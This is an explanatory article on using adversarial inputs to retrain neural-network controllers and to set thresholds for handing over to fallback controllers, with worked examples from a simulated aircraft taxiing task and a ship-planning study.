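# Using adversarial inputs to guide retraining and to set thresholds for handing over to fallback controllers

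## What does it mean to use adversarial inputs for retraining and for handover?

A controller is the component of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions, such as a steering angle. In some cars, aircraft and robots, the controller is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules written by an engineer. Such networks usually work well on inputs that resemble their training data and fail on some others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an introduction to the subject that people cannot always guess which inputs will cause failures. Engineers therefore search for them. An adversarial input is one found by deliberate search that makes the network or the system around it fail. It is often an ordinary input with a small change.

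Engineers can label an adversarial input with the correct answer, add it to the training data and retrain the network. They can also treat the input as evidence of a region where the network should not be in control, and arrange for a fallback controller (a person or a simpler, better-verified controller) to take over there. This transfer of control is called the handover.

### The taxiing task

Several research groups have worked on the same test problem, often under the name TaxiNet: a small aircraft has to follow the centreline of a runway using a camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the version that later studies took over. In the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolls at 5 metres per second along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. A camera on its right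 wing photographs the runway ahead. Software crops each picture, turns it grey and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels, which leaves 128 numbers. From these the network estimates the offset p, the distance in metres between the aircraft and the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A one-line control law then gives the steering angle:

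φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Offsets are positive on one side of the centreline, and headings are positive when the nose points towards that side, so the minus signs in the law steer the aircraft back. If the aircraft is 2 metres off the line and pointing straight ahead, the law gives −1.48 degrees, a gentle turn towards the centre. In the model of Katz and colleagues, the heading changes at a rate of (v/L) tan φ, where v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and back wheels. L is 5 metres, so v/L equals 1, and Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, write the same law directly as a turning rate, u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ). They count a run on this runway as a failure once the aircraft is 10 metres or more from the centreline.

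The control law does not check the network's estimates. Suppose the aircraft were still 2 metres off the line, but the network returned an offset of −6 instead of 2. The steering angle would be +4.44 degrees, and the aircraft would turn towards the edge.

### One image and its two uses

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found an image that has much this effect. About 110 metres along the runway, in morning light, a painted side-strip marking comes into the camera's view. The network's estimates fitted that marking instead of the centreline, and the controller steered towards it and off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft completed its run from the same starting point. It also completed the run at night, when the marking was too dark to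 show up. They then pasted the morning marking into the night image at different strengths, and the error in the estimated offset shrank as the marking got dimmer. These results are fairly direct evidence that the marking caused the failure. Few people would have guessed this case, since cameras normally do worse in the dark.

Nobody had tampered with this image. Many authors use "adversarial" in a narrower sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. The wider sense is more useful for controllers, because paint on a runway can cause the same accident as a deliberate attack.

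To use the image for retraining, engineers label it with the output the network should have returned, which is the true offset and heading recorded by the simulator. For handover, they label it with whether a run that starts there ends off the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues use their failure images in both ways, retraining the network with the first kind of label and using the second to train a separate classifier that recognises images that lead to failure.

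That classifier is a runtime monitor, a component that scores each input or state during operation and raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit called the deferral threshold. The network steers unless there is an alarm, in which case the fallback controller takes over. Some monitors score danger and hand over when the score is above the threshold, while others score how much disturbance the current input can take and hand over when the score is below it.

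Retraining changes the whole network, so it can affect images the network already handled well, and Chakraborty and colleagues warn that it can introduce new failures. A handover leaves the network unchanged and limits when it is in control, but this works only as well as the monitor that triggers the handover and the fallback controller that takes over.

### How far an input is from failure

Resilience is the amount of disturbance that an input or a state can take before the network's output or the system's behaviour becomes unacceptable. For a network considered on its own, the basic condition is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, up to a distance ε, if

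f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ||x′ − x|| ≤ ε

where the double bars stand for the size of the change. This suits a network that returns a label, such as "runway clear" or "runway blocked". A steering network returns numbers, and these nearly always move a little. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore allow a tolerance: as long as every pixel changes by less than a given limit, the output must change by less than a second given limit.

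Local robustness is a yes-or-no question about one chosen ε. The adversarial distance is the number behind it, the size of the smallest change to x that changes the output:

Δ(x) = the smallest ||r|| for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this definition for classifiers and calls the quantity the robustness at x. Local robustness holds for every ε below the adversarial distance Δ(x) and fails for every ε above it. A monitor can therefore use Δ(x) as its score and hand over to the fallback controller whenever Δ(x) falls below the threshold.

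For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. Let the score be w·x + b, and let the output be "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. With two input numbers, the points where the score is zero form a straight line. The shortest way from x to that line meets it at a right angle, which means moving along the direction of w. Each unit of movement in that direction changes the score by ||w||, the length of w. To bring the score to zero one has to move

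Δ(x) = |w·x + b| / ||w||

Take w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. With a deferral threshold of 0.8, the results for two inputs are as follows.

| Input | Score | Adversarial distance | Nearest point on the line | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 | 5 / 5 = 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | the network |
| (1.5, 1) | 4.5 + 4 − 5 = 3.5 | 3.5 / 5 = 0.7 | (1.08, 0.44) | the fallback |

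The classifier answers "yes" to both inputs, so its output gives no reason to treat them differently. The distance does.

The result depends on how one measures a change. The table uses ordinary straight-line length, but one can also use the largest change to any single number, as Julian and colleagues do with pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the denominator then becomes the sum of the absolute weights, here 3 + 4 = 7. The distances drop to about 0.71 and 0.5, so both inputs fall below a threshold of 0.8 and are handed over. A threshold therefore means little unless the measure of distance is given with it.

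The linear case also shows how changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider an input of n numbers, each changed by ε in the direction that raises the score. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score rises by 0.128 for a shrunken runway image of 128 numbers. The full colour image, 360 by 200 pixels with three values each, has 216,000 numbers, so at the same average weight the score would rise by 216. Julian and colleagues shrank their images mainly to get a smaller network, but they suggest that shrinking them may also make the network less sensitive to pixel changes.

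Deep networks have no such formula, so engineers usually estimate the distance by searching for a small input change that alters the output. The search can miss the smallest such change and overestimate the distance. The smallest perturbation should meet the boundary between two outputs at a right angle, as it does in the linear example. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) found that the DeepFool algorithm's perturbations often do not, so they are not necessarily minimal. An overestimate can prevent a handover that should happen. If the true distance is 0.7 and the search returns 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 leaves the network in control. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the adversarial distance, so it never overestimates it.

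### Correct, stable and safe

Adversarial distance measures whether an output is stable, meaning that small changes to the input do not change it. Stability, correctness (the output is close to the truth) and safety (the system stays out of failure states over the whole run) are easy to confuse, but each can hold without the others.

A network that returned an offset of zero for every image would be perfectly stable, since no change to the input could alter its output, but it would be wrong almost everywhere. A network can also be stable and wrong in just one small region. If it returns the same bad estimate for the image with the side marking and for every slight variation of it, the adversarial distance there is large, and a monitor that relies on distance raises no alarm while the aircraft heads for the edge.

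Correct estimates do not guarantee safety either. Chakraborty and Bansal calculated which starting states would lead the aircraft off the runway if the network's estimates were perfect. Some states near the edges still did, because the aircraft started too close to the boundary for this steering law to turn it in time. With the real network, the aircraft left the runway from additional starting states.

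A wrong estimate does not always end in an accident, either. Chakraborty and colleagues labelled images as failures whenever the estimation error passed a limit, and compared these labels with what happened to the aircraft. The aircraft completed its run from some states with large errors, probably because the steering made up for them along the way. It also left the runway from some states where the errors were small. Changing the limit did not remove the mismatch. A monitor built on such labels would sometimes hand over unnecessarily and would miss some failures.

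The evidence on stability comes from Julian and colleagues, who tested an earlier controller for the same task. Once a second, their software changed the pixels to push the steering as far as possible one way or the other, within a limit, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.02, the aircraft never got more than 5 metres from the centreline. At 0.027 the search still found no sequence of changes that ended in failure, and at 0.028 it found one that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. So an attacker limited to small enough changes can alter the steering without, as far as this search found, causing a failure. A failed search doesn't prove that no such sequence exists, and the threshold between 0.027 and 0.028 is for one controller at one starting point.

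At 0.035, pushing the output in the same direction at every step was not enough to cause a failure. Their search caused one by turning the aircraft first right and then sharply left. Testing each image in isolation would not have predicted this failure, because no single image explains it. As Julian and colleagues point out, local robustness describes one input and one output. It does not establish what happens in a closed loop, where each action changes the next image.

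Written requirements for the taxiing task make a similar distinction. Boeing required its TaxiNet system to always keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) treats bounds on offset and heading as the functional objective, and staying on the runway as a separate safety objective. An aircraft 3 metres from the centreline violates Boeing's requirement but is in no immediate danger. What a search should look for depends on this distinction. If engineers select images for their large estimation errors, they will retrain the network and design the monitor around those errors, and the small errors that lead the aircraft off the runway will remain in the system.

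### Where the two ideas come from

The term "adversarial examples" comes from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. This contradicted the common assumption that inputs very close to a training example would get the same label. They also proposed feeding the examples back into training. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues had a method fast enough to make this practical, and on one set of handwritten digits it cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Security researchers have a parallel line of work on what they call evasion attacks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) follow a classifier's gradient to find inputs that evade it, and propose this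 method to help designers compare classifiers before choosing one. The subtitle of the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the rise of the field to ten years earlier, well before the image results.

The idea of a backup controller is older and did not come from work on neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses how to keep industrial computers dependable while their software changes. *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, by the same three engineers, describes the resulting design, the Simplex architecture, which was meant to let operators safely upgrade a running system even though some of the new components would contain bugs.

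## How are inputs that make a controller fail found?

The simplest way to look for failures is to run a simulator many times from random starting points. Julian and colleagues tested their taxiing controller this way in 400 runs, under four kinds of cloud cover and at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline and never more than about 1 metre from it. These runs used unaltered images, so they could not reveal the failures that well-chosen pixel changes cause in the same controller.

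Search methods differ in how much information about the system they require. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates white-box methods, which use the system's internals, from black-box methods, which only supply inputs and observe the results. Black-box methods work on systems too complicated to analyse, but they can rarely prove that no failure exists.

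### Gradient attacks

A gradient attack is a white-box method that needs the network's weights and an image, but no simulator. For each pixel, the gradient shows how much the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attack then has four steps.

1. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the steering angle.
2. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the angle.
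3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than the allowed limit.
4. Repeat from the new image until the angle stops increasing.

Suppose the steering angle rises by 20 degrees per unit of brightness in one pixel and falls by 5 degrees per unit in another. If each pixel's brightness can change by at most 0.02, the attack brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which adds about 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 degrees. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast method takes a single step of the full size. Repeated small steps usually do better, because the gradient changes as the image does. Each step takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, so this search needs less computation than the others.

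Because the attack only follows the local slope, it can stop before finding the worst change within the limit. Julian and colleagues avoided this by using Marabou, a program that verifies properties of neural networks, to check whether any image within the pixel limit would change the rudder command by at least a given amount. Marabou either returns such an image or proves that none exists, and repeating the query with different amounts narrows down the largest possible change. This is slower, and they kept their network small partly to speed up the queries. They also tried picking the worst of 5,000 random pixel changes, which took about the same time. With a limit of 0.035, the random changes never pushed the aircraft more than 5 metres off the centreline, while the changes from Marabou took it off the taxiway.

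### Network errors and system failures

Both techniques find errors in the network's output, but how much an error matters depends on where the vehicle is. In Chakraborty and Bansal's example of a fast drone, the same prediction error is far more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway.

The steering law for the taxiing aircraft, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, gives a numerical example of the same effect. If an aircraft is on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the network reports an offset of 6 metres instead of 0 for two seconds, the aircraft drifts about 1.2 metres from the line and steers back once the estimates are correct again. An aircraft 9.5 metres from the centreline and pointing 10 degrees outwards just stays on the runway if the estimates are correct, reaching about 9.93 metres before it turns back. If the network instead reports an offset of 6.5 metres, an error half as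 large as in the first case, the aircraft turns too gently and crosses the 10-metre limit after about one second.

Feedback corrects many errors because each new image gives the controller another chance to steer back. It can't correct an error that lasts too long or comes when there is no room left. A gradient attack that looks for the largest change in steering would rank a large error that feedback can correct above a smaller one that it can't. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. To find system failures, engineers have to include the vehicle's motion in the search.

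### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a disturbance that makes the system break a stated safety rule. It turns the rule into a score that is positive while the system obeys the rule and negative when the system breaks it. An optimiser then looks for the disturbance with the lowest score:

1. Choose a disturbance and simulate a full run with it.
2. Compute the run's score.
3. Use the scores so far to choose the next disturbance.
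4. Stop when a score falls below zero, or when the budget of runs is used up.

For the rule "stay on the runway", a natural score is the aircraft's smallest distance to the runway edge during the run. If the edge is 10 metres from the centreline, the distance at any moment is 10 − |p|, where p is the aircraft's offset from the centreline in metres. In this invented example, the disturbance is a dark tyre mark, and the search can vary its distance ahead of the aircraft.

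| Tyre mark | Offset p after 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 s (m) | Distance to the edge (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m ahead | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 8, 7, 6, 5, 5 | 5 |
| 30 m ahead | 2, 5, 8, 4, 1 | 8, 5, 2, 6, 9 | 2 |

The search keeps the mark at 30 metres because the aircraft came within 2 metres of the edge during that run, even though it ended closer to the centreline. Next, it tries positions near 30 metres. If a mark at 25 metres gives offsets of 2, 6 and 10.5, the score is −0.5 and the search has found a failure, also called a counterexample.

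A search that always keeps the lower-scoring disturbance can get stuck on one that scores lower than its neighbours but still does not make the controller fail. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey by Corso and colleagues, therefore sometimes accepts a higher-scoring disturbance, with probability exp(−β × increase in score). It accepts an increase from 2 to 3 with a probability of 37% when β is 1 and 5% when β is 3.

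More complicated rules work the same way. If a condition must always hold, its score is the minimum over time, and if it must hold at some point, its score is the maximum. Two conditions joined by "and" take the lower of their scores. If one condition is in metres and the other in degrees, the search may respond to only one of them. Engineers can rescale the quantities but may not know their ranges in advance, as Corso and colleagues point out.

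Falsification with a general optimiser needs only a simulator that accepts a disturbance and returns a score. However, it takes many runs, because the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. With only two choices per second, a 26-second run has about 67 million possible sequences. If the simulator can save and reload its state, the search can use less computation by returning to the middle of a promising run and trying different continuations.

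### Bayesian optimisation and learned models

Bayesian optimisation spends extra computation on choosing each simulation, which is worthwhile when simulations are slow. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses the model to predict the score of any untried disturbance and the uncertainty of that prediction. One common rule is to try the disturbance with the lowest value of the prediction minus twice the uncertainty. If disturbance A has a prediction of 2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, its value is 1. If B has a prediction of 3 with an uncertainty of 2, its value is −1. The search tries B even though its predicted score is higher, because the prediction is uncertain enough that B might still be a failure.

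This method works best when there are only a few numbers to adjust, such as the position and darkness of a mark. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) notes that the method scales poorly as the number of inputs grows. The paper also argues that the method ignores most of what each run records about how the system moves, because it models only the relation between disturbance and score.

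Their own method learns a surrogate, a model that imitates the system's motion but takes less computation to run. After a first run with a random input, they train a neural network to predict how fast the system's state changes, then fit a compact formula to that network. An optimiser uses the formula's exact gradients to find the input with the lowest score. Because the surrogate may be wrong, they run this input on the original system. If the system still satisfies the rule, the counterexample was spurious, and they add the run to the training data and start again. In one successful case, the surrogate predicted a score of −2.13 and the actual score was −2.01.

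Kötz and colleagues tested this on a simulated magnet that a neural network keeps floating at a target height. One rule requires the magnet to return within two seconds whenever it strays too far from the target, and to stay there for one second. The method made the controller break this rule after 3 runs on average, by changing the target rapidly. When other approaches could also design their own inputs, eight of them needed between 27 and 386 runs on average, but a tool called FReaK needed 2. The abstract's claim of "orders of magnitude fewer experiments" therefore holds against some of these tools, but not against FReaK on this rule. The figures for the other tools come from a 2024 competition, not from new runs, and the comparison counts runs, not computing time. The test also covers a single system with a simple state, so the results may not carry over to a controller that depends on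 camera images.

### Adaptive stress testing

A falsification search can stop at any failure, however unlikely. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, so it needs a probability model of the disturbances. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Here the actions are disturbances, and the program gets more reward for making the controller fail.

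At each step before the run ends, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance applied at that step. A run gets a large penalty only if it ends without a failure, and the penalty grows with the distance from failure. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so among the disturbance sequences that cause a failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most probable.

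Julian and colleagues applied this to the taxiing controller in 2020. Searching over 128 pixel values at every step would have been impractical, so they reduced the choice to one number, the strength of the disturbance, with its sign giving the direction of the push. Marabou then computed the pixel changes. They took the probability from a bell curve centred on zero, so large pixel changes counted as less likely than small ones.

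One study compared two learning methods for finding failures. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance sequences and explores the promising branches more often. It took 1 to 6 hours for a single starting position. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate the value of each disturbance. It took 24 to 36 hours, but its result applied to any starting position. Tree search found failures that were more likely to occur when there were only two disturbances to choose from, while deep Q-learning did better with six.

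The most useful result was tracing one failure to the gaps between the centreline's painted dashes, a cause that engineers could act on. In the right-then-left failure at a limit of 0.035, the aircraft crossed the centreline in one of these gaps, where disturbances within the same pixel limit changed the steering much more than elsewhere. When Julian and colleagues replayed the learned disturbances from different points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed in a gap. The disturbances also darkened the lines at the taxiway's edge, which suggests that the network relied on those lines.

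Calling a failure "most likely" in these results indicates little about how often it would occur on a real taxiway. The 26-step failure at a pixel limit of 0.028 had a log-likelihood of −125.8, while the 11-step failure at a limit of 0.04 had one of −98.1. The stronger disturbance was rated more likely because it needed fewer steps, and each step multiplies in another small probability. The probability model also depends only on the largest pixel change, so a pattern designed by Marabou gets the same probability as random speckle of that size.

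### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis asks which starting states lead to failure, and answers for all of them at once. It begins with a signed distance l(x), which is positive when state x is safe and zero or negative when x is a failure. For the runway, l(x) = 10 − |p|. The value function is the smallest signed distance along the run that starts in state x at time t and lasts until time T:

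V(x, t) = min l(x(τ)) over all times τ from t to T

where x(τ) is the aircraft's state at time τ. This is the score from the tyre-mark example, now computed for every starting state. A positive value is the margin in metres at the closest approach to the edge. A negative value means that the aircraft will go past the edge before time T, even if it is on the runway now. The states with V ≤ 0 make up the backward reachable tube.

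The calculation works backwards in time. The value of a state is the smaller of its own signed distance and the value of the state the aircraft will be in a moment later. If an aircraft is 9 metres off the line and will be at 9.6 and then 10.2 metres, the signed distances are 1, 0.4 and −0.2. The last value carries back to the first state, so V = −0.2 there too.

Computing the tube requires knowing how the controller steers in every state, but no formula gives the camera image for a state. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore used sampling. They divided offset, heading and position along the runway into 101 values each, rendered an image for every combination, about a million in all, and ran each image through the network. The resulting tube identifies the images that lead to failure without a search through pixel space. It also showed that near the runway edges, when the aircraft pointed away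 from the centreline, little of the runway was in view and the network's estimates were poor.

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A fourth variable at the same resolution would require 104 million images. Learned approximations avoid the full grid, and Chakraborty and colleagues used one to cover several times of day and cloud conditions. Other methods compute reachable sets forwards, from a set of starting states to every state the system might enter. These methods often overestimate the set, so it can include failures that the system would never reach.

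### Physically plausible disturbances

A search for failures that can set every pixel freely will find images that no camera would produce. Chakraborty and Bansal note that not every array of 256 by 256 colour pixels is a valid picture of the real world. A failure on an impossible image is weak evidence about the vehicle, and retraining on it wastes effort on a situation that will not arise.

Engineers can restrict the search by limiting the size of the change, as in the pixel tests. They can also penalise unlikely or forbidden behaviour. Corso and colleagues describe a driving study that used such a penalty to make the simulated cars around the test vehicle obey traffic laws. Another option is to change the simulated scene, such as the paint, light or starting position, and let the simulator render the image. This keeps shadows and perspective consistent from one frame to the next, which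 separate pixel changes do not guarantee.

Each restriction also limits which failures the search can find. The side marking that misled the taxiing network came from an ordinary morning scene, and a search limited to night images would have missed it. Julian and colleagues said a later study should include skid marks and reflective puddles, which their pixel limit did not represent well. Simulated scenes contain errors too, so a counterexample from a simulator still needs to be checked on the real vehicle where that is safe.

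### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no input that makes the controller fail, the strength of that evidence depends on the search method. Marabou can prove that no change to an image's pixels within a given limit will alter the output by a given amount, but the proof applies only to that image and that limit. A reachability calculation covers all the states on its grid, but only under the lighting and scenery that the engineers rendered, and it is approximate between grid points. Manganaris and colleagues point out that falsification gives no guarantee of correctness when it finds no counterexample.

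Independent random runs support a statistical conclusion about the failure rate, provided the disturbances occur as often in the simulator as in real use. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of N runs without a failure would be 0.99 to the power N. This drops below 5% at 299 runs, so 299 runs without a failure rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 runs. Corso and colleagues give a looser, general bound, which would require about 18,400 runs for the 1% case.

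These figures do not apply to the runs of a guided search, which are neither independent nor typical of real use. Importance sampling partly solves this problem by making dangerous disturbances more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. If wet patches appear ten times as often in the simulator as on real runways, each failure on a wet patch counts as a tenth of a failure. This method estimates the failure rate from fewer runs, but it becomes unreliable when the chosen disturbances miss the ones that cause failures.

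Even a good search can miss a failure that exists. In the magnet experiments, Kötz and colleagues repeated their search ten times on the hardest of the three rules, allowing up to ten runs per search. Six searches found a counterexample and four found none.

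## Does retraining on failures make a controller safer?

Engineers can retrain a controller on the failures a search finds in two ways. In adversarial training, a small search runs inside every training step, so the network learns from the worst disturbed version of each example that the search can find. In counterexample-guided retraining, engineers train the network first, search the whole system for failures, add them to the training data and train again. Both methods tend to reduce the kind of failure they train on, but they can make the controller worse at its ordinary task.

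### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make the average loss small. The loss L measures how far an output is from the correct answer. Adversarial training minimises the same average after a search has disturbed every example as harmfully as it can. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

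min over θ of (1/n) Σ max L(yᵢ, f_θ(x̃)), with the maximum over every x̃ for which ||xᵢ − x̃|| < ε

Here xᵢ is one of the n training inputs, yᵢ is its correct answer and ε is the limit on the disturbance.

In a made-up example, a network estimates the aircraft's offset in metres as 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two pixels. One training image has pixel values (0.6, 0.2) and a true offset of 0.8 metres. The network returns 1.0, so the error is 0.2 and the squared loss is 0.04. The training step below allows each pixel to change by up to 0.1.

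1. Find the worst image. The estimate is already too high, so the attack raises it further by brightening the first pixel and darkening the second. At (0.7, 0.1) the network returns 1.3, and the loss is 0.25.
2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. It is twice the error times the pixel values, or (0.7, 0.1).
3. Move the weights a small step against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, they change from (2, −1) to (1.93, −1.01).
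4. Go to the next image and search again, because the worst disturbance depends on the new weights.

After this step, the worst-case error on the image falls from 0.5 metres to 0.45, and the error on the unaltered image falls from 0.2 to about 0.16.

Training that lowers the worst-case error can raise the ordinary error. In this network, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which came to 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 at the start. Training can reduce it by fitting the images better or by shrinking the weights, but a network with smaller weights also responds less to real differences between images. Suppose a faint line on the runway makes one pixel 0.05 brighter than average when the aircraft is 1 metre to the left, and 0.05 darker when it is 1 metre to the right. A network with a weight of 20 on that pixel reads the offset perfectly, but an attacker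 who can change the pixel by 0.1 can cause an error of 2 metres. A network with a weight of zero ignores the line and is wrong by 1 metre with or without an attack. The second network has the smaller worst-case error, so adversarial training moves the weight towards zero, and the network loses a cue that works on every ordinary image. Lechner and colleagues describe this as trading nominal performance (performance on ordinary inputs) for worst-case performance.

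In a deep network, repeated gradient steps can miss the worst image, so a low loss during training does not rule out a stronger attack. Interval bound propagation avoids this by replacing each pixel with a range and calculating a range that contains every possible output. In the example, pixel ranges of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.3 give offsets between 0.7 and 1.3 metres, and no attack within the limit can push the offset outside that range. In deep networks the calculated range may be wider than the true one, and the method is hard to use on large networks.

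After adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues' network still misread more than one in six attacked digits. Adversarial training on individual images also does not search for failures that build up over many images, such as the right-then-left failure in the taxiing task.

### The counterexample-guided loop

Counterexample-guided retraining can work with whole runs.

1. Find failures by falsification, stress testing or verification.
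2. Label each one with what the controller should have done.
3. Add the labelled cases to the training data.
4. Rebalance the data, so that the failures have an effect without crowding out ordinary cases.
5. Retrain the network.
6. Search again, this time against the new network.

Labels are easy to get in image classification, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. In control problems, how easy they are to get depends on the task. The taxiing simulator supplies the correct answer with every image. A network that learns by copying a human driver needs the human to demonstrate what to do in the new situation. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct action, because the controller practises the failing scenario and a penalty for failure pushes it towards other behaviour. Engineers can also label a whole region with a safety rule. Lechner and colleagues'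 robot must not drive forward when an object is within 20 centimetres, so any of the four commands that keep it still or move it backwards counts as correct.

By the time a failure becomes visible, sometimes no action can prevent it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is already too fast to brake before an obstacle. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If engineers label the state 30 metres from the obstacle with "brake", the retrained car still crashes. One second earlier it was 50 metres away, and braking there would have prevented the crash. Engineers therefore have to search backwards along the run for the earlier state and label that one. For the same reason, retraining the taxiing network to estimate better can't fix the failures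 that start too close to the runway edge.

Rebalancing matters because failures are usually rare. If engineers add 50 failure images to 10,000 ordinary ones, the failures make up 0.5% of the data and may have little effect. Counting each failure image 22 times raises their share to about 10%. A larger share makes the network more likely to handle the failure images correctly, but also more likely to get worse on the ordinary ones.

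The best reason to stop retraining is a proof that no counterexample remains. Without a verifier, engineers stop when they run out of time or when a search of a fixed size finds nothing, which is weaker evidence than a proof. Kresse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on counterexamples may never end, because each round can introduce new failures while removing old ones.

### Ships that practise their own violations

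*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) built this loop into the training of a simulated ship, which has to reach a goal and obey the international collision rules when it meets another vessel. The study covers crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, the three in which the ship may have to give way.

In every training round, the software draws 16 starting situations. For each one, an optimiser tries up to 320 sequences of manoeuvres for the other vessel, looking for one that makes the current controller break a rule. The other vessel must also obey the rules, so any violation can be attributed to the controller. The resulting scenarios go into a pool of 1,024, each replacing the oldest, and the controller trains on random samples from it.

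A rule such as "if you meet another vessel, give way" holds automatically when the vessels never meet. A plain falsification score doesn't separate this case from real compliance, so Müller and colleagues score the rule's condition and its required action separately. Their optimiser first steers the vessels towards an encounter, and only then tries to make the controller violate the rule.

The study compared three optimisers with a baseline trained on random scenarios. The training settings were tuned for the baseline, which should give it an advantage. Each version was trained ten times and tested on 10,000 random scenarios.

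| Result on random scenarios | Random practice | Practice on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ship reaches the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| A give-way encounter occurs | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Ship obeys the rule, when an encounter occurs | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| No violation, counting all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |

Compliance within encounters clearly improved, rising by about 11 percentage points. But the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, and these figures varied by about 1 point between repetitions. The ships retrained on violations broke the rules less often per encounter but got into more encounters, which nearly cancelled out the improvement.

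The drop in arrivals is much larger. Müller and colleagues attribute it to a trade-off between obeying the rules and heading for the goal, and their example runs show the retrained ship making wider evasive turns. Some ships may also have run out of time after a detour. A scenario lasts 20 minutes, and reaching the goal, about 10 kilometres away, takes almost 17 minutes at the highest speed that carries no penalty.

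The advantage was larger on difficult scenarios. Müller and colleagues drew another 10,000 scenarios from the pools that the searches had filled during training. The baseline obeyed the rules in 35.9% of these encounters, and the ships trained on violations did so in 71.7% to 73.3%. However, these scenarios resembled the ones those ships had trained on, and the searches had targeted earlier versions of the controllers. A new search against the finished controllers could find a higher failure rate. The ships trained on violations still broke the rules in more than a quarter of the encounters, and Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard, such as a provably safe fallback controller, before anyone uses the trained ship in practice.

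### Retraining until a verifier finds nothing

Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use a loop that ends with a proof. They do not retrain the controller itself. They train a control barrier function h, which assigns a number to every state. The states where h is at least zero form a region in which the system can stay safe, because from each of them some allowed action keeps it inside the region. The condition for such an action u in state x is

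h(f(x, u)) − h(x) + γ(h(x)) ≥ L × w

where f(x, u) is the next state without any disturbance, w is the size of the largest disturbance, L limits how much h can change per unit of distance, and γ sets how fast h may fall. Suppose h is 0.5 now, γ takes 90% of h, L is 2 and w is 0.04. The action must then lead to a state where h is at least 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. A disturbance can lower this by at most 0.08, so h stays positive.

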